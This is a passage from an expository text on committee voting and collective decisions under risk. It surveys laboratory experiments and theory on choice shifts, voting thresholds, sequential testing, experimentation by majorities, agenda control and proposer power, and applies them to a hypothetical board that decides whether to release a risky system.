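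The majority's proposal won 81.1% of the 159 disagreements that ended in a decision, and the single dissenter's won the rest. If each group had followed a randomly chosen member, the majority would have won 66.7%, so even under a unanimity rule the outcome was fairly close to a majority vote. Dissenters won 26% of the disagreements in which their proposal had the higher average payout and 13% of the others. They also did better when they wrote more. In groups that failed to agree at the first attempt, the person who had written last in the chat was more likely to win. Zhang and Casari suggest that some of these people were reluctant dissenters who threatened to block any agreement.

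When the risky option had the higher average payout, groups chose it a little more often than individuals did (61.7% compared with 57.4%). When the certain option was worth more, groups chose the risky option less often (0.4% compared with 2%). Groups were therefore closer to risk neutrality, which means choosing whatever pays most on average.

In *Decision process and preferences over risk under the "endogenous decision rule"* (2021), Morone, Nuzzo and Temerario let groups settle disagreements however they liked, because many groups outside the laboratory have no fixed voting rule. The experiment had 300 students in Bari make ten choices between a safer and a riskier lottery, alone and in groups of three who could talk for as long as they wanted. Over all ten choices, groups and individuals took about the same amount of risk, but groups were more likely than individuals to choose whichever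 lottery paid more on average. The researchers did not record the discussions, so nobody knows which rules the groups used.

Harrison and colleagues, Baker and colleagues, Shupp and Williams, and Masclet and colleagues each ran a similar experiment with groups of three, and the results were mixed.

| Experiment | How the group settled a disagreement | Groups compared with individuals |
|---|---|---|
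| Harrison and colleagues | Majority vote without discussion | No difference |
| Baker and colleagues | Discussion, then a majority vote if needed | More cautious when the chance of the high payout was low, bolder when it was high |
| Shupp and Williams | Discussion, then the average of members' bids if needed | The same pattern |
| Masclet and colleagues | Up to five votes without discussion, then a random choice | More cautious |

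Where members could talk, groups mostly moved towards the option with the higher average payout, whatever the rule for settling disagreements. That would explain why some researchers found bolder groups and others found more cautious ones, since the option with the higher average payout could be the riskier or the safer one, depending on the gamble. The main exception is Masclet's groups, whose members could not talk. The experiments differ in so many other ways that this is only a plausible reading.

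### Votes that may not count

Voting in a group differs from choosing alone, even if a member sees no evidence, hears no argument and learns nothing about her colleagues' wishes, because her vote may not affect the outcome. According to expected utility theory, this should not change how she votes, because she should vote as if her vote would decide the outcome.

In *Choice Shifts in Groups*, Eliaz, Ray and Razin developed a theory of why people vote differently in a group than they would choose alone. It uses two numbers: the probability *a* that a member's vote decides the outcome, and the probability *b* that the group chooses the safe option when her vote does not decide it. They assume that she gives extra weight to the chance of the worst outcome. She then votes more cautiously than she would choose alone if *b* is above some threshold, and more boldly if it is below. They proved that,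 within a broad class of preferences, people behave like this if and only if they make the choices typical in Allais's problem.

A numerical example by Jagau and Offerman (2018), in *Defaults, normative anchors, and the occurrence of risky and cautious shifts*, shows how it works. The safe option pays €5 and the risky one pays €20 with a 50% chance and otherwise nothing. The member values a prospect at

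5 × (chance of getting at least €5)² + 15 × (chance of getting €20)².

The safe option is worth 5 to her, and the risky one is worth 5 × 0.25 + 15 × 0.25 = 5. She is therefore indifferent between them when deciding alone.

Suppose that her vote counts 40% of the time and the group otherwise chooses the safe option. If she votes for safety, she gets €5 for certain, which is still worth 5. If she votes for risk, she has an 80% chance of at least €5 and a 20% chance of €20, worth 5 × 0.64 + 15 × 0.04 = 3.8. She votes for safety, because voting for risk would give up a certain €5. If the group otherwise chooses the risky option, voting for safety is worth 3.8 and voting for risk is worth 5, so she votes for risk. She faces a large chance of getting nothing however she votes, and reducing it slightly is worth less to her than the chance of €20 that she would give up.

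The theory implies that a safety board's default affects how members vote, as well as which side needs more votes. If any change needs unanimity, members who are undecided about a new system would vote to hold it back, because it can't be deployed unless everyone agrees. But if they were undecided about a system already in use, they would vote to keep it running. An older explanation, that people take more risk in groups because they feel less responsible for the result, would predict riskier votes in both cases.

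Jagau and Offerman tested the theory against a simpler one, that people go along with the majority. Their 280 subjects in Amsterdam first made six choices alone between a guaranteed €7 or €8 and a riskier prospect that usually had a higher average payout. They then made similar choices in groups of five. In some versions, a default took effect 60% of the time whatever the subject chose. In some, subjects learned what most of their group had chosen when alone, and in some, one subject's choice could determine everybody's payment.

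When subjects knew only the default, they switched towards it in 26.6% of the cases where they could and away from it in 24.4%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The results fit the theory better for switches from the safe option to the risky one, which were significantly more common when the default was risky (25.8%) than when it was safe (18.0%).

The majority had a much larger effect than the default. When there was no default, subjects in the minority switched 42.1% of the time, and subjects in the majority switched 14.4% of the time. When the choice also affected the others' payments, the figures were 52.9% and 14.5%. When the default and the majority pointed in different directions, subjects followed the majority more often.

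These results are evidence against the theory of Eliaz and colleagues as the main explanation for choice shifts, at least for small gambles, though it may still describe some people. The theory assumes that everybody underweights the chance of a good outcome, but many experiments have found that people overweight such chances when they are small. *Group-Shift and the Consensus Effect* derives similar shifts from a broader class of preferences, in which people lean towards what they expect the group to choose. The two explanations are hard to tell apart in real groups, because the option the majority favours is often also what will happen if one member's vote does not decide the result.

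The figures are also quite noisy. Subjects who already agreed with the majority still switched about 14% of the time, and Jagau and Offerman did not run a version in which nothing changed between the two rounds. Some of the switching by minority members was therefore probably indecision rather than conformity, but the gap of almost 40 points when others' payments were at stake is too large to be explained by indecision alone.

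An earlier experiment by Gurdal and Miller also conflicts with the theory. The group took the risky option unless every member voted for the safe one. The theory predicts bolder votes under that rule, but subjects became more cautious. They may have followed a general norm of caution in groups. Or they may have realised that their vote mattered only if everyone else voted for the safe option, and not wanted to impose a gamble on the others.

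### From small gambles to catastrophes

The arithmetic in these studies is the same at any stakes. If members have single-peaked preferences and vote for what they want, a majority vote on a single scale gives the median member's choice, whether they are dividing $5 or setting the limits for a chemical plant. But the stakes may greatly affect how people change their minds in groups.

The subjects in these experiments typically earned about $20 or less and did not risk their own savings. Expected utility theory gives people almost no reason to avoid a fair gamble that small, so a group that moves towards the highest average payout is correcting a mistake. However, a safety board might be wrong to do the same. Suppose a release has a 99% chance of earning $10 million and a 1% chance of losing $500 million. A risk-neutral group would accept it because it earns $4.9 million on average. If the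 loss would bankrupt the company or include deaths, a cautious member who objects may understand the decision better than the others. The results on risk neutrality would then be a reason to worry about discussion, because members who argue for the higher average payout seem to have an advantage.

The chances in the experiments were also much larger than those that matter for catastrophes. In the gambles that Zhang and Casari, Morone and colleagues, and Jagau and Offerman used, the chance of winning the better prize was usually between 5% and 90%, and the subjects knew exactly what it was. None of these studies shows what a group does when the chance of disaster is 1 in 10,000 and one member thinks it is 1 in 100.

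Finally, a board imposes risk on other people. Only the last of these experiments comes close to this situation, and it suggests that people are more careful when their choice affects others. Subjects who had chosen the risky option when deciding alone, then learned that most of their group preferred safety, switched to safety 67% of the time when they could determine everybody's payment. In the reverse case, subjects switched to the risky option 37% of the time. Each figure comes from only about two dozen people, so the difference may not be reliable. The effect also depended on knowing what the others wanted, and the customers and neighbours who bear the risk of a release are not there to tell the board.

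Conformity is the finding most likely to carry over to real boards, because board members have more reasons to go along with each other than strangers do. A board that wants the median of its members' own tolerances should have each member write down an acceptable level of exposure before anyone hears the others' answers. If members instead state their levels in turn, and behave like Jagau and Offerman's subjects, up to half of those in the minority could change their answer before the vote.

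## Voting again as evidence comes in

A board can usually decide a risky question over several votes. It can order more tests, release a system to a few users first, and later widen the release or withdraw it. Drug regulators work this way, and AI companies review their models in stages. Each vote affects both what happens now and what the board will know when it next votes.

Suppose the example board has a cost ratio of 20 and three clean signals out of five, one too few for release. Holding the system permanently has an expected cost of 0.90 wrong holds. If all five members examine the system again, and the board releases it when at least six of the ten signals are clean, the expected cost falls to 0.46. The second round is worthwhile if the testing and the delay together cost less than 0.44 of a wrong hold.

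### When to stop testing

The statistician Abraham Wald showed in the 1940s that deciding after each piece of evidence whether to collect more is more efficient than fixing the amount in advance. Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues (2022), in *Individual and Collective Information Acquisition*, tested how well groups do this. Their 254 participants guessed which of two equally likely states was true and earned $2 for a right answer. A screen showed the current probability of each state as evidence built up, and waiting cost 40 cents a minute.

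Some people decided alone, and others in groups of three whose members saw the same evidence and earned the same amount. A round ended as soon as two members agreed on a guess under majority rule, or all three under unanimity. Since members had the same information and aim, the voting rule should have made no difference. In theory, everyone should stop when one state is 81% likely.

| Who decided | Average chance of being right | Average time |
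|---|---|---|
| One person | 77% | 34 seconds |
| Two of three | 73% | 23 seconds |
| All three | 82% | 47 seconds |
| Theory | 81% | 39 seconds |

Unanimity did better because the member who was hardest to convince decided when to stop. Reshidi and colleagues simulated groups of three from people who had decided alone. The simulated unanimous groups closely matched the real ones, but real majority groups were much hastier than simulated ones. One explanation is that members want a say, and under majority rule only the first two matching votes count. Another is that people accepted weaker evidence the longer they waited, so a member who expects her colleagues' standards to slip may prefer to settle the matter now.

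After the cost of waiting, unanimous groups earned only about 2 cents more per round than majority groups. The choice of rule matters more to outsiders who suffer from a mistake and do not pay for the delay, because majority groups were wrong about 27% of the time and unanimous groups 18%. The published version, *Sequential Sampling by Individuals and Groups* (Reshidi, Lizzeri and colleagues, 2025), also concludes that unanimity was better. *Voting Rules in Sequential Search by Committees* (Mak, Seale and colleagues, 2018) reaches the same conclusion for committees of three that inspected options one at a time and accepted or rejected each.

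Theory gives another reason to worry about majority rule when members differ. Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues (2018) show in *Deliberating Collective Decisions* that impatient members do more damage under majority rule than under a supermajority rule, and that stricter rules lead to longer and more accurate deliberation. They also find that all members of a balanced committee would rather let a moderate chair decide when to stop deliberating than require unanimity.

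In Reshidi's experiment, the group needed unanimity to stop with either answer. A board that requires five votes for release and treats anything less as a final hold uses a different rule, because one doubtful member can end the testing. An equivalent rule would require four or five votes to settle the question either way, and the board would keep testing until it had them.

### Learning by trying

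Some evidence about a risky option comes only from using it. *Learning While Voting* (Strulovici 2009, published in *Econometrica* in 2010) models a group that chooses at every moment between a safe option and a risky one, and learns about the risky one only while using it.

The safe option pays every member *s* per unit of time. The risky option is good for some members and bad for others, and whether it is good for one member is independent of whether it is good for another. It pays nothing to members for whom it is bad and pays the others lump sums at random times. These arrive at an average rate λ and pay an average of *g* per unit of time, which is more than *s*. A member's first lump sum proves to everyone that she is a winner. Until then, the probability *p* that the option is good for her falls as time passes.

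Consider first one person deciding alone. If she were short-sighted, she would compare the expected income *pg* with *s* and give up when *p* fell to *s*/*g*. But trying the option might also prove that it is good, and she could then enjoy it from then on. If *r* is the rate at which she discounts the future, she is indifferent when

*pg* + λ*p*(*g* − *s*)/*r* = *s*.

The first term is her expected income now. The second is the rate at which proof arrives, λ*p*, multiplied by what proof is worth, a permanent rise in income from *s* to *g*. Writing μ for *r*/λ, the cutoff is

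*p* = μ*s* / (μ*g* + *g* − *s*).

With *s* = 1, *g* = 2 and μ = 1, this cutoff is one third, while the short-sighted cutoff is one half. Between the two cutoffs, she accepts a lower expected income to learn.

Trying a risky option is less attractive to a member of a group than to a person deciding alone, for two reasons. The option may turn out badly for her while the majority benefits and votes to keep it, which Strulovici calls the "loser trap". Or it may turn out well for her while the others vote to abandon it, which he calls "winner frustration".

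Take a group of three that votes by simple majority, with the same values of *s*, *g* and μ. One member is already a winner, and the other two are unsure. If one of them also becomes a winner, the two winners will keep the risky option for good. An unsure member is therefore indifferent when

2*p* + *p* × (2 − 1) + *p* × (2*p* − 1) = 1.

The last term is the effect of her colleague's success, which would permanently leave her with an option worth 2*p* to her instead of 1. This term is negative when *p* is below 50%, and it raises her cutoff from 33% to 37%.

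If nobody has benefited yet, the three stop even sooner, at 42%. The table compares these cutoffs with those that would maximize the three members' total payoff. The times assume that all three start at 50% and that a good option takes a year on average to produce its first payment.

| Members who have already benefited | The majority stops at | The best policy for the three together stops at |
|---|---|---|
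| None | 42%, after 4 months | 38%, after 6 months |
| One | 37%, after 7 months | 15%, after 21 months |
| Two or three | Never | Never |

The gap is largest when one member has benefited. The two unsure members ignore her gains, and they also value learning less because they may lose control of the decision. Strulovici proves that in this setting majorities never experiment more than is best for the group. In a very large group, each member has so little influence that everyone behaves like the short-sighted person.

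Faster learning does not always solve the problem. In a group of five with two known winners, the other three vote to stop once each has a 25% chance of being a winner, even if continuing the trial would give almost instant answers. The next winner is equally likely to be any of the three, and would give the winners a majority to keep the risky option. If an unsure member is the next winner, she gains 1. If one of the other two is, she loses 0.5, because she can no longer stop the risky option, which is worth 2 × 25% = 0.5 to her, compared with 1 for the safe option. The loss is twice as likely as the gain, so her average gain from continuing is zero.

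### Why the required majority should rise

Requiring unanimity for the risky option removes the loser trap, because nobody can outvote a member who wants to stop. But it makes winner frustration worse, since a winner can keep the option only if everybody else wants it. In the group of three with one winner, the unsure members stop at 41% under unanimity, even earlier than under majority rule. Letting a single vote continue the risky option removes winner frustration but makes the loser trap as bad as it can be. Strulovici proves that no fixed threshold is always better than another.

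A voting threshold that rises on a preset schedule can achieve the best policy exactly. In the group of three, one vote should be enough to continue for the first 21 months, and two votes should be required after that. If nobody has benefited by six months, all three members have the same interests and choose to stop. If one member has benefited, she can keep the trial going until month 21. If two have, they can keep the option permanently. The threshold rises because an option that is good for enough people should have produced more winners by month 21.

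The group has to fix the schedule at the start, when nobody knows who will win and all three members would accept it. If they instead vote on the next threshold as they go, the side in control can choose one that suits it. Strulovici shows that voting this way can fail to produce the best policy.

### When the news is harm

In this model, news is always good, so members become less confident in the risky option when none arrives. In safety trials the news is usually bad, because a system runs normally until there is an accident. Strulovici also considers this case, in which the risky option pays a steady income but causes occasional losses for members for whom it is bad. Unsure members become more confident with every month that passes without a loss, so a trial can end only when it harms another member.

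If a board votes again as evidence comes in, its trials may run too long or too short. Suppose the five members of a board each run a plant that is trying a new process. Two plants have had accidents and expect to lose 3 each a month if the trial continues, while the other three expect to gain 1 each. The trial continues by three votes to two, even though the plants together would lose 3 a month. Before it began, the same members might have refused a trial that was worthwhile for the group, because each feared ending up in the harmed minority.

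This finding limits the use of a rising threshold in safety decisions. The threshold works because time without news is usually evidence against the risky option, but in safety decisions it is evidence in favour.

Majority rule can produce even stranger results when both good and bad news can arrive. Suppose three members don't yet know how a risky option will affect them. If it harms one, she will vote against it, so each of the others now has a veto and is more willing to continue. If one benefits instead, a second member's success would trap the third in the trial, so the two who are still uncertain become more cautious. The trial therefore tends to continue after harm and stop after success. Members may refuse it even when its expected payoff is higher than that of the safe option. Strulovici shows that requiring unanimity for the risky option prevents this, which is an argument for giving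 each member a veto over a trial that could harm members individually.

### Two laboratory tests

Freer, Martinelli and Wang (2019), in *Collective Experimentation*, tested a simplified version of the good-news model on 96 students in groups of three. A risky project had a 50% chance of suiting each member, and paid her 500 tokens if it did and 50 if it did not. The safe project paid everyone 350. After a group voted to begin the risky project, each member it suited had a 50% chance of learning this. The group then voted on whether to continue, members had a second chance to learn, and a final vote decided the outcome.

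In theory, a majority should vote to stop at the middle vote if exactly one member has had good news, because an unsure member expects about 346 tokens from continuing and 350 from stopping. The three members together would gain from continuing, so the theoretically best rule skips the middle vote and takes a majority vote only at the start and the end.

In the experiment, groups did better when they voted by majority at every stage. Compared with choosing the safe project from the start, they lost an average of 3 tokens with the middle vote and 14 without it. One reason is that groups with exactly one piece of good news stopped only 33% of the time at the middle vote, so the problem the best rule was meant to solve was smaller than predicted. Another is that about a quarter of the members who had received no good news still voted for the risky project at the end, when it was worth only 140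 tokens to them on average. The middle vote gave groups an extra chance to abandon a project they might later adopt by mistake.

| | With the middle vote | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Groups adopting the project when one member had good news by the end | 22% | 36% |
| Groups adopting it when two or three had | 75% | 94% |

The 11-token difference is only about 1% of the 1,050 tokens that a group earned from the safe project, and groups did better with practice under both rules. In the last five rounds, groups gained 8 tokens with the middle vote and lost 1 without it. The temptation to stop was worth only 4 tokens, about 20 cents, so it is not surprising that many people ignored it. The experiment is stronger evidence that extra votes can catch mistakes than it is that people do not fear the loser trap.

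Hudja, in *Essays on Experimental Economics and Innovation*, tested the continuous version of the model and found more support for it. In rounds where everyone should eventually have given up, groups stopped earlier than people deciding alone, and earlier than was best for the group. Groups waited longer when more members had already won. But both groups and individuals stopped earlier than the theory predicts, whereas Freer's groups were too optimistic. Neither experiment tested situations where the news comes in the form of harm.

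### Boards whose members share an outcome

Strulovici's results depend on members having outcomes that can differ, like countries in a joint programme or the heads of divisions that a reorganisation may help or hurt. The directors of a company mostly share one outcome, since a release that ruins the company harms all of them. Strulovici notes that when the option is good for everyone or bad for everyone, voting leads to the right amount of experimentation. Members also learn from each other's experience, so in the group of three, news would arrive three times as fast and the cutoff would fall to 20%, from 33% for a person deciding alone.

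Members who share an outcome may still have different cost ratios, and this affects their demand for evidence. *The Role of Information in Collective Decisions* (Figueroa, Guerra and Silva, 2026) compares what a member would pay for information if she decided alone with what she would pay for the group to have it. She would pay more for the group to have it if she would probably disagree with the group's decision without the information, and less if she would probably disagree with the decision the group would make with it. This holds for any voting rule and any way of gathering information.

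Suppose a member of the example board has a cost ratio of 3 and most of her colleagues have a ratio of 10. At a 20% chance of danger, she wants to release and they want to hold. A test that is right 90% of the time would make them agree, since everyone would release after a clean result and hold after an alarm. If she were deciding alone, the test would be worth 0.46 times as much to her as avoiding a wrong hold. On this board it would be worth 0.66 times as much, because without the test the board will hold.

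If her colleagues had a ratio of 1.5, they would release without a test, and an alarm from a test that was right 70% of the time would not change their minds. That test would be worth 0.18 to her if she were deciding alone, but it is worth nothing on this board.

In Strulovici's theory, members start out alike and come to disagree, which is why they want too little information. Members of a safety board often disagree at the start, and strong evidence brings them together, so they may want too much. Figueroa and colleagues tested the theory on university students in Colombia, who each voted in a group with two computer players. The results fitted the theory when the information could change which option a student preferred, but were inconclusive when it could not.

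### Harm that nobody can undo

In Strulovici's main model, a failed trial costs members only the income they lose while it runs. He leaves irreversible decisions to later work, but irreversibility changes the problem for a safety board in several ways.

A board can reconsider a hold next month but may not be able to take back a release, so the process favours release if supporters can keep asking for another vote. Suppose the example board needs four clean signals out of five, examines the system afresh every month and ignores earlier results. A dangerous system then has a 3.1% chance of passing each time, but a 31% chance of passing at least once in a year.

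Counting all the evidence together helps but is not enough. If the board keeps testing until clean signals outnumber alarms by two, the margin that a cost ratio of 20 requires in a single vote, it will eventually release every safe system, but also 18% of the dangerous ones. A margin of four reduces that share to 3.4%, and a safe system takes about ten signals on average to reach that margin. A board that can keep testing should therefore require stronger evidence before an irreversible release than a board that can decide only once.

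A person deciding alone cannot lose by having the option to wait, but a group can. Messner and Polborn (2012), in *The option to wait in collective decisions and optimal majority rules*, study a group that can carry out a project now or postpone the decision. They find that the members may be better off without the option to postpone, and that the best voting rule is a supermajority.

Second, a staged release limits the harm only if the harm depends on how many people use the system. Suppose the board has no test results, the chance of danger is 1 in 5, and releasing a dangerous system is 20 times as bad as holding a safe one. If the loss from holding a safe system is 1, the expected loss is 0.8 from holding and 4 from a full release. A trial release to 5% of users has an expected loss of only 0.2 if it does 5% of the damage and always reveals the danger. If the trial sometimes misses the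 danger and the board then releases the system to everyone, the trial is better than holding only if it catches more than about 84% of dangerous systems. If the harm can spread by itself, the expected loss from the trial may be 4, the same as from a full release.

Third, a limited release can change the default. Under a four-vote rule, three worried members could have blocked the system at the start, but they cannot withdraw it after its release. The board can avoid this by approving each stage for a fixed period, so that the release ends unless four members vote to renew it. If users can copy the system and keep running it, an expiry date does not help, and the board should treat the first stage as a full release.

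## The order of options, speakers and votes

A limited release gives a board a third option, and with three options the result of a majority vote can depend on the order in which the board votes on them. Suppose three board members, Ana, Ben and Cara, must choose between a wide release, a release to vetted users and a hold, and they rank the options differently.

| Member | Likes best | Second choice | Likes least |
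|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Wide release | Vetted release | Hold |
| Ben | Vetted release | Hold | Wide release |
| Cara | Hold | Wide release | Vetted release |

Cara's ranking makes sense if she expects vetted users to leak the system. A vetted release would then be about as dangerous as a wide one and earn much less.

By two votes to one, the board prefers a wide release to a vetted one (Ana and Cara), a vetted release to a hold (Ana and Ben), and a hold to a wide release (Ben and Cara). This is a majority cycle, so whatever the board chooses, two of its three members would rather have one of the other options.

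Committees often choose among three options by voting on two of them and then putting the winner against the third. If members vote sincerely, for whichever of the two they prefer, the option introduced last wins here. Wide release beats vetted release and then loses to a hold. If the chair instead starts with vetted release against a hold, vetted release wins and then loses to wide release.

Members who think ahead will vote differently. Suppose the board votes first between wide release and vetted release, then between the winner and hold. Ana can work out that a wide release would lose the final vote and a vetted release would win it. Voting for her favourite would help produce a hold, which she likes least. She does better by voting for the vetted release, which then wins both votes 2–1. Cara likes this result least but cannot prevent it.

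| First vote | Option that enters last | Result if members vote sincerely | Result if members vote strategically |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide against vetted | Hold | Hold | Vetted release |
| Vetted against hold | Wide release | Wide release | Hold |
| Hold against wide | Vetted release | Vetted release | Wide release |

In a three-way cycle, the option that enters last wins if members vote sincerely, and the option that beats it wins if they vote strategically. Miller shows that in longer votes of this kind, a late place also helps an option under sincere voting and hurts it under strategic voting. In parliaments that vote on amendments first, the status quo always comes last. Strategic voting therefore makes the status quo easier to change, which usually makes a release more likely when a board is considering a new system.

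Miller's example from politics has the same pattern of preferences. In the 1950s Adam Clayton Powell, a congressman from Harlem, regularly proposed amendments to deny federal money to states that practised racial discrimination. When he proposed one to a bill giving states money for schools, most Northern Democrats ranked the amended bill first, the original second and no bill last. Southern Democrats ranked the original first, no bill second and the amended bill last. Republicans ranked no bill first, the amended bill second and the original last. The amendment passed, but the amended bill failed, so the schools got no money from it.

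Northern Democrats could have saved the original bill by voting against the amendment, as Ana voted against her favourite. But Miller points out that this would have angered many of their voters. Board members whose votes are public may face the same problem. Another reading is that Republicans disliked the amendment and backed it only to defeat the bill. An opponent of a release could likewise vote for a safety condition so expensive that the release then fails. The political scientist Gerry Mackie disputes many of the supposed historical cycles, so the case is better as an illustration than as proof that cycles are common.

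If every ranking is equally likely for each member, the chance that no option beats both others is 5.6% for three members choosing among three options and 6.9% for five members. The chance that no option beats all the others rises quickly with the number of options, to about half with 11 options and a very large number of voters. Miller calls this assumption a worst case, because real preferences usually have some structure, and researchers who have looked for cycles in election data have found few. Cycles are more likely when a board divides a fixed benefit, such as a budget, because a majority can always do better by cutting someone else's share.

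### Options on a single scale

The cycle disappears if Cara ranks the vetted release second. All three members' preferences are then single-peaked on a scale from hold to wide release, as in the vote on exposure levels, where the median member's choice won. The vetted release beats each alternative 2–1, so it wins whichever two options the board votes on first, whether members vote sincerely or strategically.

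This holds only if each vote is between two options. Many boards instead vote on complete plans one at a time and adopt the first to win a majority. Suppose the chair first asks whether to approve a vetted release. Ana votes no because she hopes for a wide release, and Cara votes no because she hopes for a hold. The board must then choose between a wide release and a hold, and Ben's vote decides in favor of the hold. The board has rejected the vetted release, even though a majority preferred it to each of the other plans.

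Ana could prevent this by voting for the vetted release, but only if she knows that Ben prefers a hold to a wide release. If Ben preferred the wide release, Ana should vote no and Cara should vote for the vetted release. Ana's and Cara's best votes therefore depend on Ben's second choice, which they may not know.

If the chair asks about the wide release first, nobody needs this information. Ben's vote matters only if exactly one colleague has voted for the wide release. That colleague prefers a vetted release to a hold, so Ben can safely vote no and join her in approving the vetted release at the next vote. Andreas Kleiner and Benny Moldovanu proved a general version of this result in *Content-Based Agendas and Qualified Majorities in Sequential Voting* (2017). When preferences are single-peaked, members can vote sincerely, whatever they believe about each other, if the board votes on extreme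 options before moderate ones and makes the extreme ones at least as hard to adopt. Under simple majority, the board then chooses the option that would beat every other in a head-to-head vote.

The rule is easy for a safety board to adopt because it is based on the options themselves and leaves the chair little discretion. But members must agree on which options are extreme. If Cara thinks a vetted release is effectively a wide release, she will not accept that it belongs in the middle. *Agendas in legislative decision-making* (2021) examines more broadly which outcomes strategic voters reach under different voting formats, including two modelled on legislatures' rules for the order of voting.

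### Options on two scales

A board can adjust more than one feature of most release plans. Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara must now choose both the number of users and the strictness of monitoring, each on a scale from 0 to 10. Ana wants 2 for users and 2 for monitoring, Ben wants 8 and 2, and Cara wants 5 and 8. Each member likes a plan less the further it is from their own ideal. The chair starts with a compromise of 5 and 4 and then proposes a new plan at each vote.

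| Plan (users, monitoring) | Distance from Ana's ideal | Distance from Ben's ideal | Distance from Cara's ideal | Who prefers it to the plan before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 4 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.0 | |
| 3, 5 | 3.2 | 5.8 | 3.6 | Ana and Cara |
| 8, 7 | 7.8 | 5.0 | 3.2 | Ben and Cara |
| 9, 0 | 7.3 | 2.2 | 8.9 | Ana and Ben |
| 0, 8 | 6.3 | 10.0 | 5.0 | Ana and Cara |

Each change wins a majority, yet all three members like the last plan less than the first. The political scientist Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that this is normal with two or more scales. Unless the members' ideal points balance in a special way, no plan beats all others, and a chair who faces sincere voters can lead them from any plan to any other through a series of majority votes.

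The theorem gives the chair more power than real chairs have. It assumes that members never look ahead and that the chair may keep making proposals until the board reaches the plan she wants. If Ana, Ben and Cara all knew the list of five plans in advance and voted strategically, they would end with the 5 and 4 compromise. At the first vote, Ana and Ben would see that moving to the second plan leads to the third, which both like less than the compromise, so they would vote against it.

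Miller showed that when a board works through a list of alternatives in this way, strategic voters never choose a plan that everybody likes less than another one on the list. This limits the agenda designer's influence, but boards do not always work through a simple list. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, published in 1987, found that once an agenda can take any form that parliamentary practice allows, its designer regains some influence even over strategic voters. A board can protect itself by fixing the options and their order before the discussion starts, and by keeping the original proposal available at the final vote.

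### Take it or leave it

A person who drafts the only proposal has a different kind of power, which Thomas Romer and Howard Rosenthal analysed in 1978. In their model, officials put one spending plan to the voters, and an unattractive default takes effect if the voters reject it. The officials can pass a plan that the median voter finds only slightly better than the default, even if that voter would prefer a different plan.

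On the board whose members want 10, 20, 40, 60 and 90 percent of customers to get a new system, an open vote gives 40. If instead the member who wants 90 may make one proposal that nobody can amend, and the default is no release, that member can get almost twice the level the median member wants. The median member, who wants 40, likes 0 and 80 equally because both are 40 points away, so she will accept anything up to 80, as will the members who want 60 and 90.

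In general, if the median member wants *m* and the default is *d*, a proposer who wants more can get up to

2*m* − *d*.

With a default of 20%, the limit is 60%, and with a default of 40%, the limit is 40%, so the proposer's power comes entirely from how far the default is from the 40% the median member wants. A cautious proposer can use the same power. If 90% of customers already have the system, a member who wants 10% can propose that, and the median member will accept it because 10% is closer to 40% than 90% is.

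A higher threshold limits a bold proposer. If release needs four votes, the proposer must satisfy the member who wants 20 and will accept no more than 40. But if the default is 20, it also blocks the improvement from 20 to 40. Allowing amendments is a more precise remedy, because any member can then propose 40 instead of 80 and win.

This problem is likely to arise on a safety board, because staff or executives usually write the proposal. Suppose an old system has a known flaw, and management asks the board either to replace it for all customers at once or to keep it running. Members who would prefer a gradual replacement may vote for the full one, and the minutes will record a clear majority. Management also has a reason to let the old system's problems grow before it brings the proposal. The board can avoid this by asking for at least one intermediate plan and by deciding for itself what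 happens if it rejects the proposal.

Kormendi and Plott (1980), in *Committee Decisions Under Alternative Procedural Rules*, compared laboratory committees that used simple majority rule with others that used a closed rule, which restricts members' power to change a proposal. Under both rules, the committees' choices came fairly close to the theoretical prediction, the core, which is the set of options that no group with enough power under the rules would want to replace.

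### Testing the power of the agenda

*A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how the economists Michael Levine and Charles Plott tried out their ideas in their own flying club. The members had to choose the size and make-up of the club's fleet by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about those. Levine and Plott had preferences of their own and helped to shape the agenda. They designed a series of questions that narrowed the choice step by step, and the club chose the kind of fleet that Levine and Plott wanted.

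One meeting cannot prove much, since the club might have chosen a similar fleet anyway. Levine and Plott therefore ran laboratory committees, using payments to control members' preferences and changing the order of the questions. They concluded that, within a range of circumstances, a person can control a group's decision by controlling only the agenda. *Agenda Influence and its Implications* (1977) describes how groups often narrow their options informally, through a committee report, common consent or the chair's judgement. An option dropped at this stage never comes to a vote, so the minutes may not show that anyone favoured it.

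How far the result applies to a real board depends on how freely its members talk. According to *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), the earlier experiments established the effect for committees whose members could hardly talk to each other. In a free conversation, Ana could tell Ben that she would support his vetted release, and they could agree to vote for it at every stage. Goeree and Yariv found that chat almost removed the differences between voting thresholds, which suggests that talk would weaken the agenda's influence too, though they did not test that.

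Experience also weakens the agenda-setter's control. Eckel and Holt (1989), in *Strategic Voting in Agenda-Controlled Committee Experiments*, gave committees a fixed series of two-way votes. An agenda-setter can control the result of such a series only by knowing whether members will look ahead. At first, members did not look ahead and voted at each stage for the side they preferred. Strategic voting became more common with experience. It increased more when members kept the same preferences across meetings than when the experimenters told everyone how many voters held each set of preferences.

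A standing safety board that meets every month should therefore be harder to steer than a panel that meets once. An agenda designed for sincere voters can also fail when members have learned to look ahead. On the three-member board, a cautious chair who puts hold last expects the board to hold, but members who look ahead choose a vetted release.

The order of votes causes problems mainly when the options compete with each other. *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control* (Casella, 2008) studied committees that decided a series of separate yes-or-no proposals, where each member had one bonus vote to use on any of them. In theory, a chair who sets the order can use it to signal which proposals matter most to her. In the laboratory, subjects mostly used the bonus vote on the proposal they cared about most, and the chair's control of the order made no difference to what they earned.

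People may not notice when a procedure favours someone. Plott and Merlob, in *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, had a designer steer groups through the powers of subcommittees and chairs and the choice of voting rules. The groups' decisions were close to what the theory predicted, yet the participants thought the procedure was fair. A board's satisfaction with its procedure is therefore weak evidence that the procedure is neutral.

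Two theoretical papers disagree about how far better procedures can help. *No Way Out* (2025), which lists boardrooms among its examples, argues that the features that protect a committee from manipulation by its agenda-setter also expose it to capture by special interests. *Propose or Vote* (2025) presents a procedure that separates making proposals from voting on them, and proves that it selects, in a single round of voting, the option that would beat every other. But the proof assumes that everybody knows every member's ideal point, and a board with that information would have little trouble finding the median without a special procedure.

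### Who votes first

The order of voters can matter even with only two options. Suppose the five members of the example board vote aloud in turn on whether to release a system or hold it. The cost ratio is 4, so members want to release if clean signals outnumber alarms. Each member votes for whatever the evidence so far favours, and follows her own signal if the evidence is balanced.

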